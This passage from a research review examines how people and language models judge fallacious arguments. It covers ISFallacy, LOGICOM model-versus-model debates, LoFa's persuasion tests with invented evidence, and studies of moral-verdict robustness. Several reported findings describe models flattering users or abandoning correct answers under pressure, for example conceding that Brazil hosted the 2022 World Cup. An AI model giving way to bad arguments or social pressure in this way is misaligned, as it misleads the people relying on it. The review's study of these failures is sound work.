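Information unrelated to an argument's reasoning can also influence judgments of it. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with 505 people in the United States. Each person rated the logical accuracy of 32 news comments from CoCoLoFa, half of them fallacious, on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on their group, participants read that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A control group received no information about the source.

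The label made a large difference to how people rated fallacious comments:

| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None given | 2.40 |

Ratings of the non-fallacious comments averaged 3.84 and hardly varied with the label. People were therefore more forgiving of a bad argument when they thought it was written mainly by a person.

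Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels made little difference to the models' ratings, but not all the models separated good arguments from bad ones well. Gemini gave non-fallacious comments an average of 3.59 and fallacious ones 2.35. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.2 (3.38 and 2.68) and for Claude (2.85 and 2.19). Claude rated even the non-fallacious comments below the middle of the scale, so it could wrongly call many of them fallacious if it had to answer yes or no.

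People who saw no label rated the two kinds of comment about 1.4 points apart, a larger gap than any of the models showed. The models' ratings were therefore steadier than people's, but not better. The researchers avoided politically or emotionally charged topics, so their results may not apply to arguments about abortion or euthanasia, where readers often have strong views about the people on the other side.

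### Are clear fallacies rare?

In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015), the philosophers Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci argue that defining a fallacy raises a more basic problem, a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If the definition is strict enough to make every instance clearly bad, people seldom commit the fallacy in real life. If it is loose enough to cover what people really say, it also covers a lot of reasonable arguments.

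In one of the fallacious items in Singh's test, for example, someone recovers right after starting vitamins and concludes that they must have cured him. Inferring a cause from timing alone is a textbook fallacy. But a real patient is more likely to say that the vitamins probably helped, and he may know that he had a deficiency or had been ill for months before taking them. His argument is then reasonable, although a summary of it would look just like the textbook example.

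The way researchers collect fallacies partly supports this argument. LOGIC relies mainly on teachers' examples, SmartyPat-Bench on jokes, and CoCoLoFa on people asked to write fallacies. But there are also large collections from real debates. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3,388 labelled examples from American presidential debates. Boudry and his co-authors could reply that this figure counts the labels annotators applied, and that some of the labelled arguments may be reasonable in context.

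False alarms matter even more if clear fallacies are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 arguments were fallacious, a model with 95% recall and a 30% false alarm rate would be right about only 3% of the arguments it flagged as fallacies.

The best reply to the Fallacy Fork is to concede that nobody can identify most fallacies from their form, and to use the names as prompts for what to check, as Douglas Walton's work suggests. Walton describes common patterns of reasoning and lists critical questions for each, such as whether a cited expert is really an expert on the subject. An argument is sound if it has good answers to these questions and fallacious if it fails any of them. A reader who suspects a false dilemma, for example, would look for another option, which is enough to separate the two versions of the argument in the example of the patient's daughter.

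The annotators who checked the counterparts for Singh and colleagues used this method, with the pattern and the critical question provided. The arguments included eight that the original datasets had labelled as fallacies. Two of the annotators identified seven of these, and the third identified six. People can therefore apply the method fairly consistently, at least to short comments that contain the relevant facts.

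The reply succeeds, but if we accept it, we can no longer use a list of fallacies to dismiss arguments quickly. It also means that some arguments have no correct yes-or-no label. If the doctor hadn't said whether anyone had spoken to the patient, his argument might or might not be a false dilemma. A model that called it fallacious would be guessing, and would do better to ask whether that conversation had happened.

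## Noticing and resisting a fallacy without being warned

A test of detection or classification warns the model, because the prompt asks about fallacies. People who bring an argument to a chatbot usually want advice or agreement and give no such warning. Three studies tested models without one. None is mainly about morality. One uses everyday conversations, another uses topics from newspaper debates, and the third uses factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

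### Fallacies in everyday conversations

Niu and colleagues built a Chinese dataset, ISFallacy, to measure how well models recognise fallacies unprompted. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to write short scenes in which one character commits a fallacy as subtly as possible. Three annotators discarded 11.8% of the scenes and substantially revised 35.4% of the rest. They removed hints, such as a remark that a discussion had become a "tit-for-tat argument". That left 1,260 scenes, 210 for each of six fallacies: appeal to emotion, faulty generalisation, ad hominem, straw man (attacking a distorted version of someone's position), red herring (changing the subject) and false dilemma. Combining each scene with five relationships between the speakers and eight personality traits produced 50,400 variants without adding new arguments.

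In one scene, a wife tells her husband that they can either clean the house together this weekend or go to the cinema, and that the house will become a mess if they don't clean it. The model replies as the husband. A polite husband might notice the false dilemma but not mention it, so in a second stage an interviewer, introduced as a trusted friend, asks the model whether it would clean the house this weekend, and then asks for its reasons.

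GPT-4-Turbo is given the name of the fallacy and an explanation of it, and judges whether the answers show that the tested model noticed it. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones on 1,200 replies (Cohen's kappa of 0.83). The score is the share of scenes in which the tested model noticed the fallacy, leaving out scenes where it refused to engage with the content.

The table gives results as percentages. The last two columns show unprompted recognition, first in the direct reply alone and then after both stages.

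| Model | Detection recall | Detection F1 | Classification F1 | Direct reply | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.6 | 82.1 | 49.7 | 11.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 94.3 | 97.1 | 74.6 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GLM-4 | 59.5 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 14.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.3 | 92.6 | 66.5 | 29.4 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9 | 96.3 | 78.5 | 36.0 | 52.7 |
| Average | 80.5 | 88.5 | 66.6 | 22.0 | 34.2 |

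Niu and colleagues emphasise the gap between the average detection F1 of 88.5% and the 34.2% for unprompted recognition. The gap is real, but the detection figures overstate it.

### A detection test without sound arguments

All five detection F1 scores in the table equal 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall. F1 has this value when precision is 1, which again suggests that the test included no sound arguments.

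The paper's appendix supports this explanation. The prompt for writing scenes always requires a fallacy, the annotators threw out scenes that lacked one, and all six printed examples contain one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the appendix doesn't include the detection prompt or describe the detection test separately.

Recall is the fairer figure to compare with unprompted recognition, since both are shares of fallacious scenes. Recall was 80.5% and unprompted recognition was 34.2%, so the gap is 46 points instead of 54. Some of the remaining gap may come from asking about a fallacy, because a model that answers "yes" to almost any such question will have high recall. The larger Llama model had high recall in Singh's test, but it also flagged three-quarters of the sound arguments. Without sound scenes, we can't tell how much of the 80.5% reflects skill at detecting fallacies.

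The test of unprompted recognition doesn't measure false alarms either. A model that found fault with everything its conversation partner said would sometimes identify the right fault, and the test would count only those successes.

### Which fallacies models noticed

The paper's appendix gives figures for four models, every one except DeepSeek-R1. All four noticed false dilemmas most often, in 39% to 58% of scenes, and appeals to emotion least often, in 12% to 23%. This contradicts the main text, which says that models noticed straw man and red herring most often.

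Models probably do well on false dilemmas because a natural reply exposes them. The husband only has to suggest cleaning on Saturday and seeing a film on Sunday. This would explain why GPT-4-Turbo exposed 47.6% of false dilemmas in its direct reply and only slightly more, 51.9%, after the interview. For appeals to emotion, the figure rose from 2.4% to 15.7%.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In the printed example of an appeal to emotion, Anna asks her friend Lynn to swap a rare album for a set of art books, saying that she has been through a lot lately and that the album is like a beam of light for her. Niu and colleagues call this a fallacy because Anna appeals to sympathy and doesn't argue that the two items are worth the same. But a friend's unhappiness is a reason to do her a favour, so Lynn could agree without making a mistake. In the example of faulty generalisation, a manager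 wants experienced staff to handle the most complex problems because they did so more efficiently in earlier projects. Their record is fairly good evidence for his plan. A model that accepts such arguments gets no credit, even though accepting them may be sensible.

Niu and colleagues partly accept this point about emotion, saying that the line between legitimate emotional expression and manipulation is often blurred, particularly in Chinese conversation. They also tested whether training models to be helpful and polite makes them do worse on emotional fallacies. A small Llama model did slightly better on them after this training than before, so the comparison doesn't support that explanation.

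Niu and colleagues also rescored DeepSeek-R1 under a stricter rule, which required it to point out the fallacy, name its type, explain the faulty reasoning and state the condition under which it occurs. Its score fell from 52.7% to 36.9% after both stages, and from 36.0% to 2.1% in the direct reply. They take this as evidence of a deeper weakness. The drop in the direct reply is better explained by how people talk. A husband answering his wife would rarely explain what a false dilemma is, so the looser rule suits conversation better.

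### The effect of an assigned character

The same model can notice many fallacies or almost none, depending on the character it is told to play. Niu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo on 540 of the scenes. With no assigned trait, it noticed the fallacy in 25.6% of them, close to the 27.1% it noticed in the full set.

| Assigned trait | Fallacies noticed |
|---|---|
| Critical | 59.6% |
| Rational | 32.8% |
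| Confident | 30.6% |
| Conservative | 24.6% |
| Open-minded | 24.4% |
| Emotional | 20.9% |
| Submissive | 8.9% |
| Insecure | 4.8% |

GPT-4-Turbo exposed 51% of the false dilemmas when it was given no trait but only 4% when it played an insecure character, presumably because an insecure person goes along with the options on offer. The one-word description changed how readily the model objected, since it cannot have removed what the model knows about fallacies. ISFallacy therefore partly measures willingness to contradict someone. This may also explain why GPT-4-Turbo noticed 38.5% of fallacies in scenes of conflict but only 17.9% in scenes where the speakers were looking for a compromise.

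The result for "critical" is harder to interpret. The instruction comes close to a warning, since a critical person looks for faults. It might also make the model reject good arguments, and checking this would require scenes with sound arguments.

Training in reasoning also helped models notice fallacies. DeepSeek-R1 noticed 36.0% of them in the direct reply and 52.7% after both stages, compared with 18.8% and 37.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the extra training. The two models are otherwise very similar, which makes this a good comparison. In some of the detection results, however, the same extra training went with more false alarms.

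### Refusing without seeing the fallacy

Each scene in ISFallacy comes with an action that the speaker wants, such as dropping a proposal, and the interviewer asks whether the model would take it. Niu and colleagues warn that a refusal is poor evidence that the model saw the fallacy, as in their scene about teaching philosophy in high schools. They describe four ways in which a model can miss one:

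- The fallacy misleads it.
- It simply holds to the view it already had.
- It checks only whether the claims fit what it knows.
- It misunderstands what the speaker means.

A model in the second or third situation may well refuse the action. But if it refuses only because it already had a view, it would reject a good argument too. If it refuses because it disputes a fact, that won't protect it from a fallacy built on correct facts. The doctors' false dilemma about the patient's daughter could be such a fallacy, because everything they said about the disease could be true.

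Taking the action the paper calls misguided isn't always a mistake either. In the straw man example, a father wants to limit his son's time online to an hour a day. The son complains that this makes it sound as if he only plays games and watches videos, and adds that he often goes online for assignments and classes. The misguided action here is reconsidering the limit, but the schoolwork is a good reason to reconsider it, even if the son exaggerated what his father said.

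Niu and colleagues don't report how often models agreed to the actions, so ISFallacy gives no rate of resistance.

### Debates between models

An experiment from summer 2023, now mainly of historical interest, did measure whether models changed their positions. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) describes LOGICOM, a set of debates between two language models. The persuader, GPT-3.5, tries to convince a debater, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of a claim. After each round a moderator, usually Google's PaLM, decides whether the debater now agrees. Each debate lasts at most ten rounds.

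The 200 claims came from 100 topics in a debate series in *The New York Times*. Each topic supplied two opposing claims, for example that declawing a cat should be illegal and that it should be legal. Some of these are moral questions, but Payandeh and colleagues don't report them separately. They ran every claim three times under each of three conditions:

- The persuader argued alone and was meant to use logical reasoning.
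- A second model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies.
- A second model rewrote them to be persuasive and fair.

The third condition tests whether editing by a second model is enough to make the persuader more convincing. According to the abstract, fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 "41%" and GPT-4 "69%" more often than logical reasoning did. These percentages are meant as relative increases, not as the share of debates that the fallacies won, but they don't match the increases calculated from the rates in the paper.

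| Debater | Agreed, persuader alone | Agreed, with fallacies | Difference | Relative increase | Increase in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 37% | 8 points | 28% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 37% | 67% | 30 points | 81% | 69% |

The rates also include debates in which the debater agreed from the beginning, so the 67% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Payandeh and colleagues found that, of the debates that began with disagreement, 16.1% ended in agreement for GPT-3.5 and 20.3% for GPT-4, with all three conditions combined.

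The results still differed between the conditions, especially for GPT-4. In 28% of cases, GPT-4 accepted a claim from the persuader with the fallacious helper and rejected it from the one with the logical helper. The reverse happened in only 0.8%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 17.7% and 10.5%. Both persuaders had a helper, so help from a second model doesn't explain the effect on GPT-4.

It is less clear that the fallacies do. Payandeh and colleagues noticed that the persuader didn't always use the most compelling argument, so the supposedly logical debates may have been weak. The persuader was told to be convincing, but its arguments weren't required to be sound. The instructions for the fallacious helper also list "False information" among the fallacies it may use. A false statement isn't a fallacy in the sense used here, and a debater that believes one may still reason well from it.

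An earlier version of the paper, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), includes a debate on the partly moral claim that Mother Teresa should not be canonised. GPT-3.5 first answered that it needed more evidence. The persuader replied that an AI's understanding of suffering and morality is limited, an argument the helper had labelled ad hominem. The same message repeated allegations that Mother Teresa's homes had denied patients pain relief and converted them without consent. GPT-3.5 then leaned towards agreeing, citing the patients' autonomy and dignity.

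Payandeh and colleagues present this debate as a case where GPT-3.5 fails to identify a fallacy that GPT-3.5 wrote. The model did not point out the personal attack, but nobody had asked it to look for one. It based its reasons on the allegations, which, if true, are relevant to whether someone should be declared a saint, so the debate is weak evidence that the attack changed its mind. In another printed debate, about the American teaching programme Teach For America, the same model kept its position despite repeated appeals to popularity and emotion, answering that personal stories were not enough evidence.

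### Factual questions under attack

When a model changes its answer about declawing cats, or about most other moral questions, a tester can't say that it moved from a right answer to a wrong one. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. Its dataset, LoFa, has 1,952 factual questions. For each one, language models wrote a set of arguments for a wrong answer using each of ten types of fallacy. A few sets are missing, which leaves 19,492.

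The model first answers the question, and the test continues only if the answer is right. The tester then states a wrong answer without any argument, for example that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. If the model accepts this claim, the test ends. Otherwise, the tester presents up to three arguments that commit the same fallacy. The model answers the original question again after each argument, and the test ends if it chooses a wrong answer.

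Resistance after k arguments, which Shen and colleagues call LFR@k, is

> (questions that passed both steps and whose answer after k arguments is correct or "don't know") ÷ (questions that passed both steps)

Suppose a model is asked 500 questions, answers 400 correctly and holds out against the bare claim on 350 of them. After three arguments, it still answers 280 of those 350 correctly and says "don't know" to 20. Its resistance is 300 ÷ 350, or 86%, because "don't know" counts as resisting. If resistance means keeping one's answer, the figure should be 280 ÷ 350, or 80%. In a printed example, GPT-3.5-Turbo moves from the right answer to "don't know" after one argument about learning styles and to a wrong answer after the third, so it counts as resisting for the first two rounds.

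The screening keeps errors caused by ignorance, or by a habit of agreeing with anything, from being counted as effects of a fallacy. But it also means that each model is tested on its own selection of questions. The second step removes many questions for a model that gives way easily, so its score depends on the ones it answered most confidently. The scores may therefore make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

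Shen and colleagues tested the closed models between May and July 2025. The table shows resistance after three arguments, in percent, averaged over the four sources of questions. Some of the averages in the paper are wrong (most of GPT-4's repeat its results from a single source), so the table's averages are recalculated from the results for each source.

| Model | Equivocation | False dilemma | Slippery slope | Circular reasoning | Appeal to authority | All ten types |
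|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 56.5 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.3 | 69.2 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.4 | 73.9 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.6 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 66.9 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 87.9 | 92.6 | 80.1 | 89.4 |

The three Llama models gave in to equivocation on most questions but to slippery slopes on few. Larger Llama models were more resistant overall, but barely more resistant to equivocation. By contrast, both GPT models did worst against appeals to authority, and DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation almost as well as slippery slopes.

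Shen and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the fallacies into two groups. They say models are weaker against distraction and distortion, which includes equivocation, straw man and appeal to authority, than against flaws in reasoning or evidence. But the first group also includes ad hominem and red herring, and Llama-3.1-405B resisted each of these about 90% of the time, more often than it resisted false dilemmas or hasty generalisations from the second group, so the scores for individual fallacies are more informative than the grouping.

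### Seeing the trick and giving way

The printed example of equivocation concerns the 2022 football World Cup, which Qatar hosted. The persuader tells Llama-3.1-70B that Brazil was the true host because its fans and music gave the tournament its soul. The model replies that "host" normally means the country that organises the event and that the argument is metaphorical. The persuader then says that Brazil supplied the most players. The model again points out that the persuader is redefining the word, but offers to call Brazil the "spiritual host". After a third argument, about television rights, the model praises the persuader as "a master of semantic pivots", concedes, and chooses Brazil when asked the question again.

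The model recognised the change of meaning without being asked, but gave way anyway. The advocate for philosophy teaching did the opposite, keeping the proposal without noticing the personal attack. These cases show that unprompted recognition and resistance can each occur without the other.

The example also raises a doubt about what the low scores for equivocation measure. An equivocating argument normally works because nobody notices that a word has changed its meaning. Here the persuader openly proposes a new meaning, and even calls one of its moves "this equivocation". When the model answers "Brazil", it may be using the word as the persuader asked, with no false belief about where the matches were played. The answer is still wrong, because the question uses "host" in the ordinary sense. But accepting a silly definition is a different failure from missing a hidden shift like the one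 Warren found in "human being".

The arguments for the other fallacies are also easy to see through, at least in the long example that Shen and colleagues print for the question about the Earth's crust. One argument for silicon describes its own reasoning as "circular logic". The slippery slope begins with people accepting that oxygen is the most abundant element and ends with governments rationing air and humans evolving gills. High resistance to such arguments is weak evidence that a model would resist a plausible slippery slope about euthanasia. A model can also dismiss every slippery slope in LoFa as irrelevant, because the bad consequences of believing something are not evidence that it is false. Consequences are relevant to whether a law should be passed, so a model can't dismiss a slippery-slope argument about a law for the same reason.

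### False facts inside the fallacies

LoFa's most serious problem is that its arguments contain invented evidence. DeepSeek-R1 first produces false "facts" to support the wrong answer. Its instructions recommend fake statistics, made-up study names and specific but incorrect numbers. For the question about the Earth's crust, it invents a "Granite Analysis Project" that found the crust to be 55.4% silicon by mass. The models that write the fallacies then receive these inventions along with real facts from Wikipedia.

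One resulting appeal to authority cites an invented expert, Dr Helena Richter, chair of the International Geological Union, whose team supposedly analysed 10,000 samples and found 62% silicon. If she existed and had published that result, it would be a good reason to doubt the textbooks, so a model that changed its answer would be reasoning well from false information. In one of GPT-4's failures, the argument cites a "white paper" about the first American train from a fictional heritage foundation. Perhaps GPT-4 should have been more suspicious of a source it didn't recognise, but that is a question of which sources to trust rather than of spotting fallacies.

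The second screening step doesn't solve this. It shows that the model rejects the wrong answer when nobody supports it. The tester then adds a fallacy and forged facts together, so if the model changes its answer, either could be the cause.

Three further results suggest that the forged facts matter. First, Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4 instead of DeepSeek-R1 in the system that wrote the arguments and forged their facts. The types of fallacy and the questions stayed the same, yet average resistance rose by 3 to 12 points in the comparisons they report. On one set of questions, GPT-4's resistance to appeals to authority rose from 39.2% to 74.5%. Shen and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 writes more persuasively, but its forged facts may also be more convincing.

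Second, they told GPT-4 to think step by step before answering. Its resistance to most types of fallacy improved by 7 to 13 points, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell by 1.9 points. This may be because working through an argument can reveal an irrelevant premise but not that a cited professor doesn't exist. Shen and colleagues instead suspect that training on human feedback taught GPT-4 to defer to authority, but they didn't test this.

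Third, a convincing argument for a wrong answer needn't be fallacious. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 generate arguments for wrong answers, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the reasoning was logically sound. It rated 24.6% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9.0% of GPT-4's as sound. Logically sound arguments for wrong answers would make a useful control. If a well-reasoned argument from forged facts changed a model's answer as often as a fallacious argument from the same facts, the fallacy would have contributed nothing. A second control would use the fallacy without forged facts.

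The objection doesn't explain all the differences between fallacies. For each question, the writers of all ten types received the same forged facts, so access to false evidence can't by itself explain why Llama-3.1-405B scored 29% against equivocation and 88% against slippery slopes. But the writers used those facts unevenly. In the example about the Earth's crust, the appeal to authority consists almost entirely of invented experts and findings, while the false dilemma and the slippery slope contain no invented measurements. The scores for appeals to authority, the fallacy on which the GPT models did worst, are therefore the least reliable in LoFa.

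## Resistance to bad arguments on moral questions

Unlike the factual questions in LoFa, most moral questions have no answer key. Suppose a model answers that a state may execute the worst murderers, is given an argument, and then answers that no state may execute anyone. The new answer alone doesn't show whether the model gave way to a bad argument or revised its answer for a good reason, so resistance on moral questions seems impossible to measure.

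A tester can measure a model's resistance to bad moral arguments without knowing which verdict is correct. She can argue for the same verdict in several ways and compare how often each way changes the model's answer. She only needs to know which of the arguments are good and which are bad.

### Three ways to argue for one verdict

Suppose a model has said that a state may execute a murderer who is already in prison. The tester opens three separate conversations, sends one of these messages in each, and then repeats the question.

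| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Sound argument | Killing someone is justified only to protect other people. A prisoner in a secure cell threatens nobody. So executing him is wrong. |
| Fallacious argument | Executing a prisoner in a secure cell is murder. Murder is wrong. So executing him is wrong. |
| Bare assertion | Executing a prisoner in a secure cell is wrong. |

The first message is sound only in the loose sense that applies to sound counterparts. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die will reject its first premise. But someone undecided about executions could accept that premise because of her views on self-defence, so the message gives her a reason to accept its conclusion. The second message begs the question, and the third offers no reason.

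The conclusion is the same in all three conversations, so its truth can't explain why one message changes more verdicts than another. The tester repeats the procedure with many dilemmas, always arguing against the model's first answer, and counts the changes. The figures below are invented and show changes per 100 verdicts.

| Model | Sound | Fallacious | Bare assertion | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
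| A | 40 | 35 | 8 | Yields to argument but barely separates good from bad |
| B | 40 | 10 | 8 | Responds to good arguments and resists bad ones |
| C | 40 | 38 | 37 | Gives way to anyone who disagrees |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | Hardly ever changes its verdict |

Adding a sound argument to the assertion produces 32 more changes in model A's verdicts, and adding a fallacious one produces 27 more, so the quality of the argument accounts for a difference of only 5. A test with fallacious arguments alone would rank D above B, although B is the better adviser. Steady verdicts are also poor evidence of good judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that became steadier while accepting users' framing more often.

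With 100 verdicts per version, a gap of 5 percentage points could easily arise by chance. If the tester used different dilemmas for each version, she would need about 1,500 verdicts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Using the same dilemmas for all three versions should reduce that number.

Even with this design, a model might change its verdict for a good reason after a bad argument. For example, the word "murder" might lead it to take into account that the prisoner is defenceless, which is relevant. The tester can look for this in the model's explanation, although explanations don't always reveal what changed the answer. She also needs people from both sides of the dispute to check the labels, because an opponent of executions may not notice that the second message begs the question. The messages should also contain no invented facts, which made the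 results from LoFa hard to interpret. LOGICOM included a similar comparison, but its supposedly logical arguments didn't have to be sound.

### Changes unrelated to the argument

The bare assertion may not have caused Model A's 8 changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When a model judged an unchanged post again, its verdict changed 4–13% of the time. The matched design therefore needs a fourth version, in which the tester only repeats the question.

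Wording also affects the models' verdicts. Retelling the same quarrel from a different point of view changed 24.3% of them. Adding a sentence in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong often led the models to blame the narrator more. An unsupported claim can therefore move a verdict away from the side it supports, so testers have to record the direction of each change.

The order of the messages also affects the advice models give. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind study, simulated 48,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave one consideration for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do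 it).

Swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting both in one message instead of two reversed it in 10–24%. The researchers used a single random seed for each model, so some of these reversals may be the kind of variation that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found on repeated runs. But chance can't explain why all four models gave more weight to the later consideration when the two came in separate messages. An argument placed just before the final question therefore has an advantage unrelated to its quality, so testers need to put every version in the same place.

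The test also needs dilemmas on which a model could be persuaded to change its answer. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), one model tried to talk another out of its choice. On ambiguous dilemmas, a Llama model changed the probability of Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 0.49 on average, where 1 would be a complete reversal. On dilemmas with a clearly preferable action, the change was 0.06. These models are old, but the result still matters for test design. If the answer is obvious, sound and fallacious arguments may both fail, and the test will show no difference between them.

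### Pressure without reasons

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They put an assertion, with no reason given, above each of 3,000 two-option questions. The assertion was sometimes that experts favoured one of the options and sometimes that most respondents had chosen it. Of the questions, 2,000 were moral and came from ETHICS, a dataset that assigns one correct label to each short moral judgement. The other 1,000 were factual.

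The table shows how often the strongest notes changed an answer.

| Questions | First answer wrong, note supports the right one | First answer right, note supports the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. The factual result is reasonable evidence for the first claim, but the moral result is much weaker evidence for the second. The models' first answers matched the answer key on moral questions only 50.3% of the time, and guessing would score 50% because the two options are correct equally often.

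If someone had filled in the key by tossing coins, the "right" and "wrong" first answers would be two random halves of the same set. Any model would then change its answer about equally often in both, however good its moral judgement. Such a key would produce nearly equal figures like those in the table, so the figures don't show that the models would fail to tell good moral pressure from bad if the key were better.

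The models weren't simply guessing, either. By the paper's counts, at least seven of the nine gave the same first answer to about two-thirds of the moral questions, whereas random guessing would produce that much agreement on only 18%. Yet their answers matched the key only 51% of the time, so the key doesn't separate right from wrong answers for these models. A shared preference for one of the two letters could explain both the agreement and the 51%, because Kim and Flanigan made each letter correct equally often.

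How often models comply is still informative, because it can be measured even if the answer key is wrong. Misleading notes changed 13.1% of GPT-4o's moral answers that had matched the key, and 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's. A tester who didn't include a bare assertion for comparison would attribute changes like these to her arguments.

Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer raised the average from 37.1% to 50.7%. Step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-4 against most of the fallacies in LoFa, but here the models often used the pressure as a premise. One model was given a note that reported what most respondents chose but contained no argument. The model made its own appeal to popularity, reasoning that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted and therefore morally acceptable. An instruction to ignore outside opinion unless the evidence supported it cut the average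 to 16.3%, but it reduced changes towards the key by almost as much.

Newer models may be steadier. In some of the DeepMind conversations, the user said near the start whether she thought she should do what she was asking about. This moved the final advice towards her view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2–6.5% of the scale, for GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. In individual cases, the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points. The averages aren't comparable with Kim and Flanigan's percentages, which count changed answers. Tennant and colleagues also found that models more often wrote passages justifying the user's preference after she stated it.

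Models can also be swayed by being told what they answered earlier. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then suggested a position that the model had not favoured. When the prompt falsely called this the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o came to prefer it in 90% of trials, compared with 29% when the prompt said that some people found it reasonable. The five newer models came to prefer the position falsely attributed to them in 12–42% of trials. Reminding a model of its first verdict therefore adds a cue, so a tester who includes the reminder has to include it in every version.

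### Responses to reasons

The DeepMind study also tested whether models respond to relevant information. After a model gave its advice, another language model wrote a new consideration against it. For example, if the advice was to expose a holiday resort's unethical practices, the user might reply that she had no WiFi and was leaving in two hours. In the everyday dilemmas, such replies moved the advice by up to 0.66 points on average. Claude's advice moved less, by up to 0.4. In dilemmas about what an AI system should do, Claude's advice barely moved towards an action when the new consideration favoured that action. Small talk about the weather had no effect on any model's advice.

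This is good evidence that the models separate relevant considerations from small talk. But a remark about the weather is much easier to dismiss than a fallacy. The relevant replies weren't quite arguments either. A user with no WiFi has different options, so a model can revise its advice without weighing anyone's reasoning. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their new considerations often mix moral and factual information.

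*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of persuading a model over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when the persuader relied on information and in 64.4% when it cited prominent people. Appeals to empathy, norms and values changed GPT-5's position in 60.8% to 65.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position far less often, from 15.1% of cases when the persuader cited prominent people to 29.3% when it appealed to empathy.

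If information usually offers better reasons than a celebrity's opinion does, GPT-5's narrow range resembles model A or model C. Geng and colleagues didn't check whether it does, and information can be false or irrelevant, while an appeal to values may be an excellent moral argument. They also combined 30 moral dilemmas with 30 requests that one model had refused as unsafe and another had accepted, so their percentages don't measure moral verdicts alone. They had no version that only asserted the opposite position, so we can't tell from the figures how much the reasons contributed.

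Wang and Koch's arguments concerned only moral dilemmas. Each supported a point on the seven-point scale at a chosen distance from the model's own verdict. The models' average position moved 30–50% of the way towards that point when it was one or two steps away, but only 7–24% when it was at least four steps away.

Wang and Koch checked whether the arguments for distant positions were simply worse by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position. Controlling for these ratings changed the effect of distance by only 3–19%, so the models seem to discount an argument partly because of the position it supports. A model that ignores a fallacious argument for a distant position may therefore respond just as little to a sound one. However, the ratings didn't measure soundness, and the study didn't separate sound arguments from fallacious ones.

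The number of opponents also affected models' confidence. In another experiment, three copies of the same model argued for assigned positions. Most of the stronger models stayed confident in their verdict when two copies opposed it and one agreed, but several lost confidence when all three opposed it. It is unclear from this experiment whether the third opponent added a new reason or only another vote.

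### Questions that a verdict should survive

A model is sometimes right to change its position. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites Walton's view that revising a position in light of new considerations is a legitimate part of ethical argument. Walton and Erik Krabbe also argued that discussion becomes pointless with someone who never retracts anything or with someone who avoids every commitment.

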